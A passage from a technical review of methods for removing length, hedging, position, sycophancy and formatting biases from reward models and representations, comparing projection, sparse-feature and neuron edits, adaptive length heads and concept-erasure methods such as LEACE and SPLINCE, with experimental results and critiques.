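The length experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). The length direction is the difference in means between the long and short correct solutions. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after projection.

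| Correct solution wins | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa is the only reward model tested that favours length. Making the correct solution longer lowered the accuracy of the four newer models by between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A small model's rewrite may also introduce mistakes or tedious padding, which would give a reward model some reason to lower the score, but a correct solution should still score higher than an incorrect one.

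Projection closed most of the gap in three of the newer models and barely changed accuracy on the short solutions. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa no longer favours long solutions, but it still cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and its accuracy is now slightly below 50% in both columns.

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to test whether removing a direction found on maths problems works elsewhere. DeBERTa's rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose for the four newer models, most clearly for AllenAI's, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected a rise because the edit should remove a penalty on length. But these correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they don't show whether the newer models score longer answers to the same prompt higher or lower.

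Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drops were about two points, for DeBERTa and AllenAI's model, and Skywork's two 8B models hardly changed. Fein and colleagues call the result non-inferior because they ruled out an average loss of more than five points. That margin is generous, since five points separate the top five reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured loss of 0.8 points is better evidence that the edit does little harm.

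### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-64 selection is a closer test of how developers use reward models. In it, the response the reward model scores highest is selected from 64 responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval prompts, using responses from a small Llama model. They computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, then tested it on 512 other prompts. The direction may include differences in content that correlate with length, because these responses are not contrast pairs.

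The average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five reward models. DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.168 to 0.005, but Skywork-Llama-8B's fell only from 0.134 to 0.087. After controlling for length, a judge preferred the edited model's choices to the original's for four of the five models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For AllenAI's model the win rate was 46.2%, so the edit made its choices worse.

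An older correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues estimates how the score depends on length over a whole collection of responses and subtracts the estimate. On the same AlpacaEval responses, this reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But the within-prompt correlation, the one that affects the choice among 64 answers, had an average magnitude of 0.12, slightly higher than with no correction.

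On GSM8K, where correctness is easy to check, projection reduced the average within-prompt correlation with length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points, because their correlations with length on these problems were already 0.03 or less, which left almost nothing to remove.

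### Hedging, confidence and position

Reward models often give lower scores to answers that express doubt. To find a direction for this in the models' representations, Fein and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They then removed the direction and tested the models on four collections of questions. Before the removal, hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the effect of hedging ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

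A reward model should prefer a plain statement when the answer is right and a hedged one when it is wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B was tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Before projection, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After projection, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. Its preference now depends on whether it can answer the question, but it also rewards needless hedging more often.

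The direction seems to represent hedging in general, not only the phrase used to find it. The edit changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each of these responses expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.40.

A related experiment added the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions that it could answer. The correlation should be high if the model's preferences are well calibrated. Fein and colleagues varied the strength of the projection:

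| Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed more than half of it for the two Llama models, which were better calibrated to begin with. In the Llama models, the direction apparently carried real information about confidence as well as bias. A strength of 1.5 subtracts more than the whole component, turning 3 into −1.5. The best strength differs between models, so a developer needs labelled examples to choose it.

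Reward models also favour answers based on their position in a list of options. Projection helped DeBERTa most, reducing the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on maths questions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6 points, although projection helped when the options appeared in running text instead of a lettered list.

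### Sycophancy and the style of a particular model

Fein and colleagues distinguish low-complexity biases, which a linear edit can correct, from high-complexity biases, which it cannot. They put length, uncertainty and position in the first class. Their examples of the second are sycophancy and a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's writing.

The sycophancy test added the user's own answer to each question and used only questions that the reward model could answer without it. The reward models favoured agreement 23.7% to 63.3% of the time when the user's answer was wrong (ideally 0%) and 60.2% to 99.6% of the time when it was right (ideally 100%).

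The researchers then projected out the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the user. To see whether this also removed useful agreement, they looked at questions the reward model had got wrong on its own, where a correct suggestion from the user should help. The table shows the results on BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks.

| Follows the user's suggestion | Wrong suggestion, model otherwise right | Right suggestion, model otherwise wrong |
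|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

The edit reduced harmful agreement, but in every row it reduced helpful agreement more. On maths questions, it even raised AllenAI's rate of harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%.

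As further evidence for the two classes, they ran one round of iterative nullspace projection and measured how well linear classifiers separated the relevant groups before and after. The measure was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For length, it was 0.84 to 1 before the round and 0.51 to 0.77 after. For sycophancy, it was only 0.49 to 0.77 even before the round.

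These two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because the length classifier had to tell long responses from short ones, while the sycophancy classifier had to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement. A comparable test would separate agreement from disagreement, which may well be easy. The low figures show that the representation barely marks whether the user is right, but agreement itself may still have a direction. The projection failed because agreement is sometimes the right thing to reward, and removing a direction cannot distinguish those cases from harmful agreement.

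The highest figure remaining for length, 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model, is also hard to interpret. Fein and colleagues suggest that this model encodes length in several directions. But one round of the method can leave the groups separable even when their means differ along a single direction, as in the two-coordinate example above, because it removes the direction of the classifier's weights instead of the difference in means.

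To study model style, they measured how likely each of ten language models would be to write a given response. If $s_m(y \mid x)$ is model $m$'s log-probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by the response's length in bytes, the resemblance to $m$ is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x).$$

Subtracting the median removes what makes a response likely under all the models, such as plain and predictable wording. Over 4,800 responses, the correlations between resemblance to a model's output and reward had an average size of about 0.1. Some were larger, and all five reward models favoured text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Some of this preference may be a response to quality, since a good answer may also be one that a good language model is likely to write.

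The case for calling this bias complex rests mostly on the argument that the style signal is entangled with content and may have several sources that depend on the prompt. The separability test adds little support, because one round of projection reduced the figures for style much as it did those for position. The style figures fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, and the position figures fell from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54.

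### Switching off features and neurons

A direction computed from averages can mix the cue with other things, so some researchers try to edit smaller pieces of the representation. Sun and colleagues, whose Markdown pairs were used earlier in this report to measure formatting bias, developed SteerRM to remove it. SteerRM uses sparse autoencoders that others trained on the language model underlying the reward model. For each of the first ten layers, an autoencoder turns the activations into 131,072 features.

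SteerRM runs both versions of each of the 500 text pairs through the reward model and averages every feature over the tokens. For feature $j$ and pair $i$, let $d_{ij}$ be its average activation with Markdown minus its average without. The method favours features whose difference is large and consistent:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ and $\bar\sigma_j$ measure the mean and spread of $d_{ij}$ over the pairs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It takes the ten features with the highest scores across all ten layers, sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores a response, and converts the result back into ordinary activations. One of the selected features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

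The autoencoders do not reproduce the activations perfectly. In the layers used, passing the activations through an autoencoder without deleting anything changed the reward by roughly 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, so some of the effect on accuracy may come from imperfect reconstruction.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons instead. They cover five cues: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. Over 500 examples, they correlate each neuron's activation at the last token with each cue, and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. They then set each selected neuron to its median activation. This replaces the reward $r(x, m(x))$ with $r(x, m^*)$, where $m(x)$ contains the selected neurons' activations on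 input $x$ and $m^*$ contains their medians. Each selected neuron now has the same value for every response, so it cannot contribute to a difference in score.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each edit, including two corrections that Shinoda and colleagues used for comparison. The correct response has the more elaborate style on Easy, and the incorrect one has it on Hard.

| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
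|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six Llama models | 88.1% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 73.1% | 46.2% → 53.5% |
| SteerRM, one Gemma model | 87.6% → 83.3% | 68.2% → 68.1% | 39.1% → 44.8% |
| Median neurons, GRM | 86.7% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 71.9% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| Median neurons, FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
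| Huang's length correction, FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |

SteerRM gains 7.3 points on Hard but loses 5.1 on Easy and about one on Normal. Some loss on Easy is to be expected when a reward model stops using a cue that happened to point to the right answer. The gap between Easy and Hard shrinks from 42 points to 29.5, so most of it remains. SteerRM targets only Markdown, while the styles in RM-Bench also differ in length and detail.

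Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard, but the edit also changes very little. In FsfairX it alters 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons, and accuracy on Hard falls slightly. In GRM it alters about 21,500 of 1.2 million, and accuracy on Hard rises by 1.9 points. The length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 for every character, narrows the gap in FsfairX more and also raises Normal. Part of that rise may be specific to RM-Bench, where the incorrect detailed answers in the chat section tend to be longer than the correct ones. With Huang's correction, the Easy score is lower than the Hard score, which shows that the correction reverses the bias.

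The neurons may also activate on something other than the cue. Their correlations were measured across responses to different prompts, so a neuron that activates on requests for essays would correlate with length. Fixing it at its median could remove information about the task.

### Finding the right features to remove

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a cruder edit badly damaged the same reward models. They computed the average difference between the Markdown and plain versions at each layer and subtracted that whole vector from every response's representation. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. Skywork's model scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, which indicates a strong preference for the plainer style.

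Unlike projection, this operation subtracts the same vector from every response, whether or not the response contains Markdown. Just before a linear head, that would lower every score equally and change no rankings. In earlier layers, it can push the representation of a plain response outside the range the later layers were trained on. Projection subtracts only as much of the direction as the response contains, and it reduced accuracy only slightly in Fein and colleagues' experiments. The fixed-vector experiment therefore shows that subtracting the same vector at many layers is harmful, but not that a sparse autoencoder is needed.

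The result also depends heavily on which features are removed. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in Skywork's model and removed them from Tulu, a reward model built on the same Llama architecture. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal, so the edit had also removed useful information. Removing features found in Tulu itself lowered accuracy on Normal by only 0.2 points.

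The number of pairs also matters. For Skywork's model, features found with 500 pairs raised accuracy on Hard by 9.2 points, compared with only 1.4 points for features found with 100 pairs. Sun and colleagues describe the two settings as comparable, which is true of the overall average but not of the reduction in bias.

They also tried the method on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. With 200 examples, the initial drop amounts to nine changed decisions, so this is only a first indication that the method works for cues other than formatting.

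### Effects on a policy

Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to train language models. They used each reward model to rank five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on the best and worst responses with direct preference optimisation, which learns from ranked pairs without reinforcement learning. The edit raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and language model, and raised the ordinary win rate in three.

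Reduced bias probably doesn't explain all of these gains. With GRM, the edit reduced the share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred from 54.9% to 51.7%. With FsfairX, the share stayed at about 63%, and the preferences for bold type and exclamation marks rose slightly. Yet the policies trained with the edited FsfairX improved by about two points on both win rates. The edit may have improved FsfairX's rankings in some other way, or the difference may be due to variation between training runs.

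The length penalty gave higher length-controlled win rates than the neuron edit in all four combinations, but lower ordinary win rates. With GRM and Llama 3, for example, the penalty's win rate was 44.5% with length control and 40.2% without, compared with 41.9% and 50.1% for the neuron edit. Answers with the penalty averaged 1,571 characters, down from 1,968 before this training. The neuron edit left answers about as long as training with the unedited reward model did, so a developer who wants shorter answers might prefer the penalty.

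## What happens when a surface feature carries meaning?

In one of Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty shortened the average answer by about a fifth. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the removed text was padding or something readers needed. A surface feature can predict the label by accident or because it is part of what the label means, and a method that removes the first kind of feature will usually remove the second kind too.

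### Colour and texture that define a class

Burgert and colleagues extended their suppression tests beyond ordinary photography, training the same network, a ResNet-50, on five collections of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. To compare collections of different difficulty, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images as 1.

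Networks for everyday photographs lost the most performance when the researchers shuffled pieces of the image, and little when they converted it to greyscale. The medical networks performed much worse in greyscale, except on a collection of chest X-rays, which have no colour. The networks for satellite images relied on texture more than the other two groups did, and also relied on colour.

These differences make sense given what the labels mean. A residential area has no characteristic outline, so a classifier has to recognise it by the repeating pattern of roofs and gardens. Training on repainted images, which makes texture useless as a clue, would remove much of the information a satellite classifier needs. Specialists in skin disease and tissue samples use colour in their diagnoses, and Burgert and colleagues cite Lucieri and colleagues' warning that pushing networks towards shape may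 be counterproductive in medical imaging.

The test shows that the medical networks use colour, but not whether the colour they use reflects the tissue. The colour of a tissue slide also depends on how the laboratory stained it, so a network that had learned to recognise the laboratory would lose accuracy in greyscale too.

### How much of length is information?

A longer answer has room for more content, though length itself is not content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They treat the quality of an answer as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much the answer contains that the prompt does not already determine.

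In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then judged each answer against its own ordinary answer to the same prompt. Repeating the ordinary answer three times added length but no information, and these copies won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to the ordinary ones. But when GPT-4 was told to be detailed, its answers won 65.8% of the comparisons, and when it was told to be brief, they won only 16.0%. The judge was therefore responding to more than the number of words.

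People who made the same comparisons chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the brief ones 10.8% of the time. In another result from the same paper, ten reward models gave the brief answers an average score of 1.16, the ordinary ones 3.23 and the detailed ones 4.09, which Hu and colleagues count as evidence of length bias. Since people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, the averages could equally come from reward models that had learned what people want.

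Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each test answer with a reference from its own range so that their lengths would not differ much. The last column of the table is for an instruction that asked for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed.

| Win rate | Brief | Detailed | Detailed, relevant, logical |
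|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary reference | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| People, reference of similar length | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4, reference of similar length | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |

Matching the lengths brings the win rates closer to 50%, so length accounts for part of the original preference but not all of it. The length ranges are wide, though, so a 50-word answer could still face a 190-word reference.

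Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rate with the first row and conclude that the length-controlled rate is unreliable. The second row is a fairer comparison, because both figures are meant to describe answers of equal length. The gaps then shrink from 24, 7 and 17 points to about 6, 2 and 10. The last gap is still large, and its direction is what one would expect if the regression attributed the effect of content that people valued to length.

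The same matching roughly shows how much of a policy's improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open chatbot, before and after direct preference optimisation. The training made answers about 40% longer and raised win rates against the ordinary references by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, win rates rose by 3.2 to 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

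However, more information is not always better. The answers with unrelated details had about as much information mass as the ordinary ones and still lost. In one example, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, and people preferred a short reply to the very long one GPT-4 chose.

### Letting the prompt set the value of length

If some prompts call for long answers and others don't, a reward model could learn to tell them apart. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, propose a method for this. They start from ODIN's separate heads for quality and length, with the same kind of loss to keep length out of the quality head. But where ODIN discards the length head after training, they keep it and add a third head, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

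$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + p(x)\,r^L(x,y).$$

If $p(x)$ is near zero for a request for a date and large for a request for an explanation, a longer answer gets a higher reward only when the request is for an explanation. Bu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a collection of human judgements on answers to open-ended questions. They compared their method with ODIN and with a method that balances the data so that longer and shorter answers are preferred equally often.

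| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The ordinary reward model strongly favours longer answers. Balancing and ODIN overcorrect slightly, since they make more errors when people chose the longer answer than when people chose the shorter one. The adaptive model still favours longer answers, though much less than the ordinary model, and is the most accurate.

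Bu and colleagues ran four more tests with other datasets or base models. The adaptive method was more accurate than ODIN and balancing in all four, but less accurate than the ordinary reward model in three. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, for example, it scored 59.1%, compared with 60.7% for the ordinary model.

They also trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each one's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the adaptive model won 37% of the comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. The adaptive policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, ODIN's 206 and the ordinary policy's 261. GPT-4o may be biased toward longer answers, which would favor the adaptive policy over ODIN's but not over the ordinary one.

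### What removing a correlation does to good answers

A small example shows how the overcorrection arises. Suppose half of all answers are good ($W=1$) and half are bad ($W=0$), and that 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones are long ($Z=1$). If a reward model scores every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, its scores depend only on whether the answer is good. They still correlate with length, because long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.2.

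A developer who sees this correlation might try to remove it by adding a multiple of $Z$ to the score:

$$s = W + bZ, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(s,Z) = \operatorname{Cov}(W,Z) + b\operatorname{Var}(Z) = 0.15 + 0.25\,b.$$

The correlation disappears only if $b=-0.6$, which gives these scores:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bad | −0.6 | 0 |

Long and short answers now both average 0.2. But a good long answer scores 0.6 less than an equally good short one, so the correction has introduced a length bias into a reward model that had none. A policy could gain 0.6 points by shortening its answers, compared with 1 point by turning a bad answer into a good one.

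The penalty also depends on the data used to fit it. In a new collection where good and bad answers are long equally often, $W$ is uncorrelated with length, and the corrected score is negatively correlated with it. Some of the newer reward models that penalise verbosity may have acquired the penalty this way, but confirming that would require checking their training data.

Removing a direction from the representation can have the same effect. Suppose an answer is represented as $(W, Z)$ and the reward head uses only $W$. The average long answer differs from the average short one by $(0.6, 1)$, because long answers are more often good. Projecting out this direction changes the head's weights from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.74, -0.44)$. The head's output is then about $0.74(W - 0.6Z)$, which gives the same ranking as the penalty.

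Now suppose the developer takes the direction only from pairs of equally good answers, which have the same $W$. Their difference is then $(0, 1)$, and projecting it out leaves the score $W$ unchanged. If the reward model did favour length, with a score of $W + 0.5Z$, the same projection would remove the length bonus and leave $W$.

Fein and colleagues derived their length direction for maths problems from pairs of this kind, since both solutions in each pair were correct. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of responses designed to separate the quality of the content from verbosity, and add them to the training data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that reward changes linearly with length. If the relationship isn't linear, a single direction,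 even one derived from equal pairs, could remove too much at some lengths and too little at others.

### Why invariance has a price

The same problem affects methods that make the whole representation independent of the cue. A classifier that uses such a representation must label the same share of long and short answers as good, as in the earlier example of reviews. The true shares are 80% and 20%, so its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 60%.

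*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a bound that also covers partial invariance. Let $S$ and $T$ be two environments, such as long and short answers, with error rates $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$. Let $D_Y$ be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their label frequencies, and $D_H$ the divergence between their distributions of representations. This divergence, measured in bits, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $D_Y$ is at least as large as $D_H$, then

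$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{D_Y} - \sqrt{D_H}\right)^2.$$

In the example, $D_Y$ is 0.28, so under full invariance the bound is 0.14. This is much weaker than the 0.6 from counting, but in this formula the guaranteed error grows as the two distributions of representations become more alike. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that learn invariant representations while minimising error in one environment are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. If the frequencies are the same in both environments, $D_Y$ is zero and so is the lower bound on error.

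### A conflict between two kinds of erasure

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about two goals of linear concept erasure. Overall linear guardedness, which LEACE achieves, requires the representations of long and short answers to have the same mean. Within-label guardedness requires this separately among good answers and among bad ones. If quality and length are associated, no representation can meet both conditions and keep a linear signal about quality.

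The proof takes only a few steps. Consider any linear score and suppose it meets the within-label condition. Its mean is then some number $g_1$ for good answers, whether long or short, and $g_0$ for bad ones. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of long answers that are good and $\pi_0$ the share of short ones. The mean score is $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1-g_0)$ for long answers and $g_0+\pi_0(g_1-g_0)$ for short ones, so the two differ by

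$$\beta\,(g_1 - g_0), \qquad \beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0.$$

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and the score cannot separate good answers from bad ones on average. In the worked example, $\beta$ is 0.6, the size of the penalty needed to remove the correlation.

Erasing nonlinear information as well doesn't avoid the conflict. He et al. prove that if the representation is fully independent of length, no score computed from it can both carry information about quality and be independent of length among answers of the same quality. Fairness researchers already knew this as a conflict between two definitions of a fair classifier.

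The theorem also indicates which comparisons suffer. He and colleagues measure performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread and good answers lead bad ones of the same length by $\Delta$ standard deviations, then after overall erasure

$$P(\text{good long beats bad short}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad P(\text{good short beats bad long}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

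where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta=0.6$, the first probability is 71% and the second 99%, and both would have been 92% without the erasure. The loss outweighs the gain because 64% of all comparisons between a good and a bad answer are of the first kind and only 4% are of the second. Averaged over all pairs, the chance of ranking the good answer higher falls from 92% to 79%.

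### Preserving the link with the task

One proposed repair leaves the goal of overall erasure in place but protects the information about the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, call their method SPLINCE, or SPLICE in one version of the paper. It looks for a matrix $P$ that changes the representations $h$ as little as possible on average, subject to two conditions:

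$$P\operatorname{Cov}(h,Z) = 0, \qquad P\operatorname{Cov}(h,W) = \operatorname{Cov}(h,W).$$

LEACE also imposes the first condition. The second keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. A solution exists as long as the two covariances don't point in the same direction. SPLINCE uses the task labels to determine what to keep, as does the module that restores useful variation after instance normalisation.

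In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns the first coordinate into $W-0.6Z$, apart from a constant. This lowers its covariance with quality from 0.25 to 0.16. SPLINCE restores the covariance to 0.25 by multiplying the score by about 1.56. A good long answer then scores 0.63, still less than the 1.56 for a good short one. With only two coordinates, any projection that removes the correlation with length leaves some multiple of $W-0.6Z$.

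Real representations have many more coordinates, but Holstege and colleagues prove that the advantage over LEACE can disappear there too. A new linear classifier trained on the edited representations without regularisation makes the same predictions after either edit. Both methods delete the same direction, and what remains after one is an invertible linear transformation of what remains after the other, so the classifier can compensate for any difference.

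The choice of method matters if the retraining includes regularisation, which penalises large weights, because a classifier needs larger weights to use a signal that the edit has shrunk. The choice also matters if nobody retrains the final layer, for example when a developer edits a finished reward model.

Holstege and colleagues tested the regularised case by removing gender from representations of short biographies while training a classifier to recognise professors. They varied how strongly gender and profession were associated in the training data, then tested on data with no association. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy.

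One experiment edited the last layer of three Llama models without retraining them and measured how likely each was to continue a sentence about a profession with "he" instead of "she". Some professions, such as "plumber", are male only by stereotype, while words such as "waiter" are male by definition. A regression estimated the factor by which the odds of "he" change when the stereotypical or definitional association rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

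| Stereotype / definition | Unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6 / 15.7 | 0.85 / 12.1 | 0.79 / 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8 / 20.2 | 0.88 / 16.3 | 0.81 / 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 / 19.0 | 0.88 / 7.7 | 0.82 / 13.4 |

Both edits remove most of the stereotype, and SPLINCE keeps much more of the effect of definition than LEACE does. But preserving a covariance in the representation does not keep the model's behaviour the same. With SPLINCE, the effect of definition rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. Both edits also push the effect of stereotype slightly below 1, SPLINCE further than LEACE, so the models lean a little against the stereotype. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for when preserving the covariance should help, and that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

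He and colleagues' theorem also applies to SPLINCE. SPLINCE satisfies overall guardedness and by design keeps the linear signal about the task, so it must leave some linear information about the cue among examples with the same label.

### Erasing the cue within each label

He and colleagues instead give up overall guardedness. Their method starts from a standard way to split the covariance that LEACE removes:

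$$\operatorname{Cov}(h,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances between the representation and length among bad and good answers, and $q$ is the share of answers that are good. $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean representations of bad and good answers, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of each that are long. The last term is nonzero only because good answers are more often long. In the worked example, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both $(0, 0.16)$, which represents only length, while the last term is $(0.15, 0.09)$, which represents mostly quality.

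Task-conditional LEACE applies the LEACE formula to $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of to the overall covariance, so it removes these two directions and keeps the last term. In the example, both are the length direction, so the method has the same effect as removing a direction computed from equally good pairs, and it does not change $W$. A developer needs labels for both quality and length to compute the edit, but can then apply it to new inputs without labels.

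The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Earlier work has found that classifiers use the tube as a shortcut. He and colleagues were instead concerned that a hospital sharing the representations for diagnosis might reveal who had received treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, and $\beta$ was about 0.77.

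The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The table gives areas under the curve, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. The second and third rows compare images of collapsed lungs with images that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

| | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
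| Cases without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Cases with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Before any edit, the linear classifier did better on cases with a tube, which fits the idea that it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, it did far worse on cases with a tube than on cases without one. Cases with a tube correspond to the good long answers in the worked example, and LEACE overcorrected for them in the same sense. Task-conditional LEACE roughly halved the original advantage for cases with a tube and didn't reverse it. Some of the remaining advantage may be legitimate, since doctors may treat the larger and more visible collapses first.

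The linear classifier lost 76% less accuracy with task-conditional LEACE than with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about equally detectable after either edit, and a nonlinear classifier could still detect it. The small neural network lost little diagnostic accuracy in either case, so linear erasure mainly reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers.

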